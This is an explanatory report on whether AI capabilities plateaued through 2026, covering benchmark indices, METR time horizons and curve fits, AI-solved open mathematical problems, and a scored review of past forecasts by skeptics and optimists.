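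| Record holder | Release date | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0 to 157.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

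Between late April and early August 2026, the record score rose by only 0.8 points, when the usual trend would have added almost 4. This is weak evidence of a plateau, because the shortfall was about as large as the uncertainty in a single score. The pause was also short, as GPT-6 Astra had set a new record by mid-September, according to Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

### Testing curves on later models

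People can see almost any shape in a chart with a dozen points, so in April 2026 Epoch AI tested eight kinds of curve by how well they predicted results that weren't used to fit them. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured the error on models from the following six months. It then repeated the process, adding one model at a time, to the end of the data.

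They applied the test to the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of math tests, and an index based on WeirdML V2. The first three showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, described these three measures best. Reasoning models started with a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the data don't determine exactly how fast progress is speeding up.

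The exception was WeirdML V2, which tests models on writing machine-learning programs for unusual problems. A single straight line fitted its scores best, which means progress was steady and did not accelerate. Epoch AI suggests this is because models get only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that developers haven't focused on in reinforcement learning. The index also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change of pace might not show up in it.

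None of the eight curves approached a ceiling, and only the two made of separate line segments could show growth slowing. The test was therefore better at distinguishing steady growth from acceleration than at detecting a gradual slowdown. Still, the curve that did best on most of the measures could have shown reasoning models improving more slowly than their predecessors, and it showed them improving faster.

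### The S-curve and its ceiling

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. An S-curve looks exponential at first, is steepest at its midpoint, and then levels off. They placed the midpoint on June 6, 2025, which would mean growth was already slowing. They said exponential growth was also plausible, and that they wanted to show how fragile the forecasts were rather than make a rigorous one of their own.

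Later models can still test their curve, because it implies a ceiling. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint. METR measured time horizons of 1 hour 32 minutes for o3 in April 2025 and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4 in July. A straight line between them gives about 1 hour 43 minutes on June 6, the curve's midpoint, so the ceiling is about 3.4 hours. The fitted curve typically missed METR's figures by about five minutes, so this estimate should be close.

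| Model | Date | METR's 50% horizon | Multiple of the 3.4-hour ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 0.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours | 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 3.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | reported November 2026 | about 40 hours | 12 |

METR had published its figure for Claude Opus 4.5 more than six weeks before the paper appeared, so a model had already exceeded the ceiling. Even the lower end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6, 5.3 hours, is above that ceiling. METR changed its tasks between these measurements, but that is unlikely to explain a twelvefold difference.

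The S-curve failed even though it had fit the earlier data better than METR's exponential, which was typically off by about 18 minutes. Ge and colleagues minimized squared errors in minutes, so missing a 150-minute horizon by 10% counted 900 times as much as missing a 5-minute one by 10%. As a result, a few models from 2025 determined most of the curve's shape.

The early part of an S-curve also gives almost no information about its ceiling. Suppose a horizon starts at one hour and at first doubles every period. The table compares its growth under ceilings of 100 and 10,000 hours.

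| Periods | Ceiling of 100 hours | Ceiling of 10,000 hours | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 4 | 13.9 | 16.0 | 16 |
| 6 | 39 | 64 | 64 |
| 10 | 91 | 929 | 1,024 |

After four periods, the ceilings differ by a factor of 100 but the horizons differ by only 15%, far less than METR's measurement error. METR gives the same reason for not fitting an S-curve. Its exponential fit also doesn't rule out a ceiling, because a ceiling of a few months of work would fit the data up to 2026 just as well as no ceiling.

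Ge and colleagues also proposed a more complicated model, in which the horizon is the product of two S-curves, one for base models and one for reasoning. They put the midpoints at November 2024 for base models and June 2026 for reasoning. Each curve can at most double after its midpoint, so the ceiling must be less than four times the horizon in June 2026. They expected that horizon to be close to METR's original trend, which would put it at about seven hours and the ceiling below 28 hours. GPT-6 Astra's work-week horizon exceeds that ceiling too, though by less than the possible error in the human times.

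Their broader idea, that a series of breakthroughs can look like one smooth exponential, doesn't depend on those dates. In this view, progress continues only as long as researchers keep finding new methods.

### One frontier, several companies

The separate speedups at OpenAI and Anthropic that nostalgebraist pointed out fit that idea. OpenAI's models held most of the records after its speedup, so the frontier trend was mainly OpenAI's trend. Anthropic later caught up and set some of the records.

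The ECI scores allow a rough check. The table divides the difference between two models' scores by the time between their releases.

| Company | Period | ECI points per year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 to GPT-4o (March 2023 to May 2024) | 2 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o to o3 (May 2024 to April 2025) | 20 |
| OpenAI | o3 to GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2025 to April 2026) | 14 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (February 2024 to September 2025) | 13 |
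| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Fable 5 (September 2025 to June 2026) | 22 |

These rates depend on the choice of models, and the last could easily be off by five points. Still, OpenAI's progress slowed after the initial jump from reasoning but remained far faster than before it. If Anthropic follows the same pattern, its progress will slow somewhat too. The frontier can therefore advance smoothly while one company slows, as long as another is catching up. The trend would be more likely to slow if every leading company had already made the same one-time gain.

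### Horizons in company data

Benchmarks favor work that a computer can grade, and reinforcement learning improves that kind of work. Small test suites can also reward narrow skills. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's older suite had only six tasks of two to four hours, most of them cybersecurity contests, so a developer could have lengthened a model's measured horizon by training on such contests.

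In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer and investor Naam (2026) looked at figures that OpenAI and Google published on how AI performs in their employees' work. At 80% reliability, the time horizon was about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates that convert the same models' ECI scores into METR horizons were roughly six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI, or 41 and 33 times as long. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's extrapolated trend.

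The size of the gap is less informative than it looks, because an 80% horizon is very sensitive to requests that no system could fulfill. If 10% of employees' requests are impossible or too vague, a model has to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. That alone would cut GPT-5's 80% horizon by more than half, given its success curve. With 15% impossible requests, the horizon would fall to less than a fifth of its original length, and with 20% the model couldn't reach 80% at any task length.

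But a constant share of impossible requests would shrink the horizon by about the same factor every month, so it can't explain why the internal horizon grew more slowly. That slower growth is Naam's more important finding for the plateau debate, but it covers only four months, and the long METR-based horizons in the comparison were converted from another index rather than measured. Still, Faisal reports that OpenAI agrees its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks. Naam's data show slow growth rather than no growth.

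In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six recent models on work its own staff do. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of that standard and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two have nearly the same ECI score. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble identifying the main findings. However, two Claude models matched a paid contractor at analyzing a data center. A single round of tests can't show a trend, but the 17-point gap shows that models with similar ECI scores can differ considerably in how well they do real work.

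METR's November update gives some evidence that models have improved at work that requires judgment. Its staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and found none of the designs good enough to use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas a year earlier it had rated every model "clearly below the bar". METR has too few tasks of this kind to calculate a growth rate.

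### Open mathematical problems

Some of the clearest evidence against a ceiling comes from open problems rather than benchmarks, because a model can't be trained on a solution that nobody has found.

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes the credit. He says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, but OpenAI denies this. In November, he and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that does not use an outside force.

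In October OpenAI proved the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science. *The Mathocalypse* (Scott Aaronson, 2026) quotes Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof uses a completely new construction. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, followed in November.

These results were part of a much larger change. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved within six months. That was more than mathematicians had resolved from 1992 to 2025, when they never resolved more than four in a year. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade, so AI systems were not just refuting conjectures with lucky counterexamples.

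The proofs show that AI systems gained abilities that no earlier system had, but not how much work those abilities require. The Navier–Stokes effort took up to 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of continuous work by one agent. Mathematics is also unusually easy to check, so these results don't contradict the short horizons in Naam's data. When OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, it reported solutions or progress on 372, or about 9%. A mathematician can use a proof checker to discard the failures, but few employers would accept that success rate from an assistant whose mistakes they had to find themselves.

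## How have forecasts of a plateau fared?

Forecasts that AI's abilities would stall between 2022 and 2026 have been wrong so far. Forecasts of trouble with pretraining were more accurate, at least for OpenAI, and the claim that larger models would stay unreliable has held up well. Most people who expected progress to continue underestimated it, though progress was slower than a few well-known predictions.

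### How to score a forecast

A fair score depends on four questions:

1. What exactly did the forecaster claim?
2. By when should it have come true?
3. On what measure?
4. Has enough time passed to judge it?

The forecaster's original wording counts, not a later summary. A forecast without a deadline stays unresolved unless it describes the present. For example, a claim that scaling has "already" reached its limits can be tested against the next few models.

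The Brier score measures the accuracy of forecasts that state a probability. It is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, admits that he gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by December 2027. OpenAI's system solved one in September 2026, so his score is (1 − 0.07)², or about 0.86. Hardly any plateau forecasts include a probability, so most can't be scored this way.

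The table covers both sides of the debate. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can do nearly any intellectual work as well as people can, though forecasters disagree about the details.

| Forecast | Deadline | Measure | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus, March 2022: deep learning may already be reaching scaling limits | The present | Reasoning, common sense, truthfulness | Wrong about reasoning, unsettled about trustworthiness |
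| Marcus, March 2024: no massive advance this year | End of 2024 | No GPT-5, or a disappointing one | Right by his measure, wrong by the ECI |
| Musk, April 2024: AI smarter than any one human | About the end of 2025 | None given | Too fast |
| Narayanan and Kapoor, June 2024: developers can't use synthetic data to add volume | The present | Amount of training data | Wrong |
| Narayanan and Kapoor, June 2024: scaling alone won't lead to AGI | None | None agreed | Open |
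| Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor, December 2024: too early to call model scaling dead | None | None given | Right |
| AI researchers, December 2024: AI will solve a problem like the Millennium ones | About 2054 (median) | A solution | Too slow by about 28 years |
| Marcus, start of 2025: no AGI this year | End of 2025 | His own criteria | Right |
| AAAI survey, March 2025: scaling current methods is unlikely to yield AGI | None | None agreed | Open |
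| Greenblatt, 2025: an eight-hour time horizon is plausible | August 2025 | METR's tasks | Too fast by a factor of 3.5 |
| Newport, August 2025: AI might not get much better than this | None | None given | A question more than a forecast, but AI did get much better |
| Cotra, January 2026: a 24-hour time horizon | End of 2026 | METR's tasks | Too slow |
| AI100 panel, November 2026: scaling is running into limits | The present | Data and compute | Right about the growth of data, doubtful about pretraining |

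### Were the skeptics talking only about pretraining?

When a plateau forecast scores badly, skeptics often reply that it applied only to making models bigger. In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, Marcus describes his 2022 forecast as a prediction that "pure scaling of LLMs [large language models] would eventually start to run out". He thought industry insiders had confirmed it in late 2024, when news reports described disappointing new models.

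His original claim was stronger. *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, his 2022 essay in Nautilus, suggested that "we may already be running into scaling limits in deep learning", rather than that we eventually would. GPT-4 came out a year later and brought the largest drop in OpenAI's pretraining loss until 2026, so the original claim was wrong even about pretraining.

As evidence, Marcus cited research from DeepMind and elsewhere in which models larger than GPT-3 improved little on toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. The DeepMind model was presumably Gopher, and later that month the Chinchilla experiment showed that Gopher was badly undertrained. So some of what looked like a limit on scaling was a mistake in how developers had allocated their compute.

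The "eventually" version of Marcus's forecast did much better, since OpenAI's pretraining loss barely improved between GPT-4 and late 2025, except in GPT-4.5. The loss then fell quickly in 2026, though he could reply that this was due to better algorithms rather than scale. OpenAI hasn't published the compute figures that would settle the matter, but Anthropic's small training runs give him some support. He was also right that scaling laws are observations and aren't guaranteed to last. Leaders of the field mocked him for the essay at the time, including Sam Altman, who replied, "Give me the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic," according to Fortune.

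The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more careful case in June 2024 in "AI scaling myths", an essay on their blog, AI Snake Oil. They pointed out that scaling laws predict only perplexity, while users care about abilities. They also wrote that scaling might have a couple of orders of magnitude left, or might already be done. That is a reasonable expression of doubt, but it is too broad to score as a forecast. Counting from GPT-4's roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations, it allows for a final training run of any size up to 2 × 10²⁷, and no company has disclosed a larger one.

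Their claims about data were specific enough to check:

- They wrote that companies were already using all the readily available sources. Two years later Microsoft trained on twice as many tokens of human text as Llama 3's whole training set, though training sets did stop growing at their old rate.
- They didn't think developers were using synthetic data to increase the volume of training data, or could. By 2026 Trinity Large and K2-Horizon had each taken almost half of their training tokens from synthetic text. Narayanan and Kapoor were right that "mindless generation" wouldn't replace good human data, but developers found that careful rewriting could add to it.
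- They thought bigger models made little business sense, since cost was already a greater obstacle to adoption than ability. OpenAI's withdrawal of the expensive GPT-4.5 fits this well. Large models returned in 2026, when Anthropic released Mythos and Fable.

Six months later, Narayanan and colleagues warned against the industry's new pessimism. They noted several possible reasons why companies had not released their larger models, including technical faults that were possibly fixable. They expected inference compute to bring quick short-term gains, mostly in areas such as math and coding where answers are easy to check, and little or no gain in writing and translation. They also expected more of the progress to come from algorithms than from hardware. This is the most accurate forecast any of the skeptics made, because they identified the method that would take over and where it would work.

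The newest claim about limits comes from the third report of AI100, published on November 10, 2026. AI100 is a Stanford project that asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) quotes the report's first takeaway, that "the scaling paradigm is running into data and compute constraints", which shifts the frontier toward reasoning and inference compute. *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the panel blames a shortage of new high-quality data and the cost of compute, and expects smarter algorithms and smaller models to lead the next phase.

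This is mostly right about 2024 and 2025 but fits 2026 less well. Twelve days after the report came out, Jakub Pachocki published the curve showing that OpenAI's pretraining loss had fallen steeply that year. The panel could not have seen those figures, and it had warned readers that the report would be out of date by the time they read it. It also did not predict that abilities would level off. The report's last takeaway calls the pace of the past five years unprecedented and says that, if the pace lasts, the next five should be just as surprising. The 2026 edition of the AI Index, an annual report from the same Stanford institute, states more bluntly that "AI capability is not plateauing." The two reports don't conflict, since the panel's concerns the inputs to training and the AI Index the results.

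### Were they talking about reliability or AGI?

In an interview with Communications of the ACM, Marcus gives a different account of the 2022 essay, saying it was about why scaling wouldn't lead to AGI. Much of its text fits this reading. Marcus complains in it that the measures that improved with scale did not capture "genuine comprehension", and he argues for combining deep learning with symbols, the explicit rules and variables of ordinary computer programs. In one of his examples, GPT-3 generated the claim that a person who drank cranberry juice with a teaspoon of grape juice in it would now be dead.

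But Nautilus also lists reasoning and common sense among the areas where scaling had begun to falter, and existing tests could measure those abilities. GPT-4.5, with its larger pretraining run, did much better at competition math than GPT-4o, and the reasoning models then scored higher still. Todd recounts that in July 2025, when Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, predicted that AI would make major advances in mathematics, Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". By October 2026, AI systems had solved hundreds of open problems. Marcus's claim was also about what AI could do, so neither defense covers it.

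Marcus's most accurate forecasts have been about reliability. For 2025 he predicted with high confidence that hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), reasoning errors and general unreliability would continue to "haunt" generative AI, and that agents would be far from reliable outside narrow uses. He later counted 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for the year as correct, and most of them do look right. Data from late 2026 also support his view, since no model that Epoch AI tested met its standard for an employee on any task.

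However, these predictions provide little evidence about a plateau. They are claims that AI will stay below some standard, which can be true whether AI is standing still or improving quickly. A model whose error rate falls from 20% to 2% still makes errors. Marcus unintentionally showed the problem in August 2025, when he published seven predictions about GPT-5 and revealed at the end that he had taken almost every word from his December 2022 essay about GPT-4, replacing the 4 with a 5 (Marcus, 2025). He meant this as proof that the same weaknesses had persisted, and it is decent evidence of that. But the predictions fit both models equally well, even though GPT-5 scored about 24 points higher than GPT-4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

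Claims about AGI are harder to test because most of them have no deadline. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics, in which 76% said that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. A respondent could give that answer and still expect ten years of rapid progress, so the result does not necessarily show that experts forecast a plateau, although people have cited it that way. The wording also leaves open what counts as a current approach. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards was already in use, but a respondent who was thinking only of larger pretraining runs could regard later systems as something new.

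Narayanan and Kapoor's statement that there is "virtually no chance that scaling alone will lead to AGI" has the same weakness, because nobody has tried scaling alone since 2024. They also leaned toward the view that language models learn only the tasks represented in their training data, in which case more data would eventually stop helping. The 2026 proofs count against that view, because the training data contained no solutions to those problems.

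At the end of 2024, Marcus also made a bet with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, over ten tasks that AI might master by the end of 2027. They range from learning a new video game within hours to writing a Pulitzer-worthy book. Marcus predicted that no single system would solve more than four of them by the end of 2025, and he says none did. The main bet has another year to run.

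### Why GPT-5 looked like a plateau

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and many users found it disappointing. Within a week, the computer scientist and writer Cal Newport published an article in The New Yorker titled "What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?" Marcus called the model underwhelming.

Against the usual trends, GPT-5 was unremarkable. Its 50% time horizon was about one and a half times that of o3, which had come out less than four months earlier. That is a doubling about every six and a half months, close to METR's original trend. People had expected more from a whole new version number. The step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 had been huge partly because OpenAI took almost three years over it. Before GPT-5 the company released o1 and o3, which used up much of the improvement in advance:

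| Comparison | Time between releases | Gain in ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 29 months | 23.8 points |
| o1 to GPT-5 | 8 months | 7.3 points |

Someone who had skipped the reasoning models would have noticed three times as large a gain as someone who had used o1. More frequent releases make the gain from each one smaller without slowing overall progress.

An earlier forecast also tied progress to a product's name. In March 2024 Marcus predicted "no massive advance (no GPT-5, or disappointing GPT-5)" for that year. No GPT-5 appeared, so he was right by his own criterion, and he deserves credit for stating one when many people thought the model was imminent. But the record ECI score rose from 130 in June 2024 to 142.7 in December, most of a normal year's progress in six months. OpenAI had named the model responsible o1 rather than GPT-5. In his review of the year, Marcus saw GPT-4-level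 models with incremental changes, with a "possible asterisk" for o3, which OpenAI had announced but not released.

For 2025 he suggested, with low confidence, that there might again be no "GPT-5 level" model, meaning a huge leap across the board, but instead models like o1 that were good where developers could make high-quality synthetic data and only slightly better than GPT-4 elsewhere. The second part was perceptive, because progress since then has been fastest on work that a computer can check, although gains elsewhere have been more than slight.

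After the year ended, Newport returned to the subject in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, arguing that agents failed to live up to their hype because no other kind of work got an equivalent of the programming agents Claude Code and Codex. He describes ChatGPT Agent spending 14 minutes trying to choose an item from a drop-down menu on a real estate site. His account describes 2025 well and agrees with other reports that training on math and code had mostly failed to carry over to messier tasks. It supports a claim about how widely people could use AI agents that year, which is much narrower than the claim in his August headline.

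### Most forecasts of progress were too slow

Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI experts came closer but also expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd found that someone who expected what these leaders promised within six months to take six to 18 months would have done quite well.

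The table shows some of the forecasts. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of very hard math problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests competitive programming. *AI 2027* is a scenario, published in April 2025, in which AI takes over its own development within a few years.

| Forecaster | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Todd | 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd | 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
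| Most forecasters | METR 80% time horizon of 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Most forecasters | AI assists with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Superforecasters | $90 billion in annualized revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| *AI 2027* | $38 billion in annualized revenue for the largest AI company in September 2026 | About $65 billion (Anthropic) |

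Todd's own forecasts on both tests were above the average, so the typical forecaster missed by even more. The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an unsolved problem like the Millennium ones was about 2054. AI solved a problem of that kind 21 months after the survey.

Todd gives two reasons for his own mistakes. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster trend that had begun in 2024 would last, so he often put his forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought in percentage points. On a hard test, going from 2% to 4% can take about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, because in both cases the model solves twice as many problems. A forecaster who sees a score rise from 2% to 4% and adds another two points will predict 6%, when continued doubling would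 bring it to 8%.

Todd's review is limited because he chose the forecasts, and most of them concern benchmarks or revenue, where AI has advanced quickly. Forecasters were more accurate about the wider economy. Most, including Todd, expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and there hasn't been one. A review of forecasts about how well AI would handle everyday office work might have found more that were too optimistic.

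Ajeya Cotra's forecasts show how quickly a careful estimate can go out of date. On January 14, 2026, when the longest 50% time horizon was about five hours, she predicted that the record at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, and most likely between 15 and 40. The long-run trend pointed to slightly less than 20 hours, and she added a little in case the recent speedup continued. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. The model solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 software tasks that METR expected to take people more than eight hours.

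In February, on her blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra called her month-old forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. She reasoned partly that very long projects usually break down into shorter ones. A programmer writing a small browser game has to keep all of it in mind because many of the decisions depend on each other, whereas a month-long project splits more easily into separate pieces. If a system can reliably do 80-hour tasks, a group of such systems might be able to keep working on a project of almost any length, although Cotra doubts that this would work completely.

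By November METR put the horizon of the best models at about a work week, or 40 hours, well above her January median but no higher than the top of the range she had thought likely. Her correction may be too high. If GPT-6 Astra had a 40-hour horizon in mid-September and horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the record would reach about 78 hours at the end of December and 100 hours in early February 2027. METR changed its tasks in the meantime, so the comparison is rough.

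### Forecasts that ran too fast

Elon Musk guessed in April 2024 that AI would be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025, which didn't happen. Marcus noticed that Musk had already retreated by the start of 2025, saying instead that AI would be able to do any cognitive task within the next few years. Earlier, in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton advised people to stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better within five years. According to Marcus's essay, AI had replaced no radiologists by 2022.

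Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, had thought there were fairly good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, as companies greatly expanded reinforcement learning and got larger training runs to work. In that scenario, the time horizon might have reached eight hours by August. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes, and Greenblatt concluded that progress had been only somewhat faster than usual. He hadn't called the fast scenario the most likely one, so this was a mild forecasting failure. Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours the following February.

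*AI 2027* underestimated revenue growth but overestimated the overall pace of events. Todd cites its authors' estimate that events have moved 70% to 90% as quickly as in the scenario. Todd's own median revenue forecast, $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026, may be too high.

The good score for company leaders in Todd's results doesn't refute Narayanan and colleagues, who argued in December 2024 that people should stop deferring to insiders. They thought inside information gave at most a few months' advantage, and that executives had financial reasons to exaggerate. Someone who always predicts rapid progress will score well when progress is rapid, with or without inside knowledge. It would take a slowdown to tell knowledge from habitual optimism, and there hasn't been one. Insiders have also disagreed with each other, and Ilya Sutskever was one of them when he announced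 "peak data".

### Where the plateau forecasts went wrong

The most common mistake was to judge all AI progress by one input. A shortage of text or a disappointing pretraining run is evidence about only one way of improving a model. AI Snake Oil itself offered a useful comparison with computer processors. In the 2000s, manufacturers stopped raising clock speeds, the number of cycles a chip performs per second, because higher speeds cost too much and no longer helped much. A chart of clock speeds shows a plateau, but computers kept improving because manufacturers put several processors on one chip and made each cycle do more work.

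A second mistake was to read a short pause as a trend. Companies release frontier models irregularly and can go months without a better one. Marcus judged 2024 just before the public could use o3, and critics compared GPT-5 with models only months old. Ge and colleagues made a version of this mistake when they fitted an S-curve with a ceiling that METR's measurements had already passed.

Most of all, the forecasters ignored the possibility that companies would move money and researchers to another method when returns from one fell. Marcus's 2022 essay considered only the alternative he favored, a hybrid of deep learning and symbolic programs. In August 2025, he wrote that trustworthy AI would need genuinely new architectures with explicit knowledge at their core. He could point out that today's agents run programs and use proof checkers, which are symbolic tools. But those tools are outside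 the model, and the progress came without the redesign he had called for.

Developers have switched to new methods before, but that doesn't guarantee they will find another. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that they run out of new methods and progress stalls. Someone who predicts a stall every year would have a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of being wrong five years in a row, and the risk in the sixth year would still be 10%. A run of failed forecasts is therefore weaker evidence against the next one than it seems, especially if the next one is based on better reasons.

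Some recent forecasts give a date and account for methods other than pretraining. *METR Time Horizons* predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, taking into account reinforcement learning, the main substitute for pretraining. The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, but the forecast runs through 2027. Wiblin expects resource limits from 2028, which would constrain every method at once.
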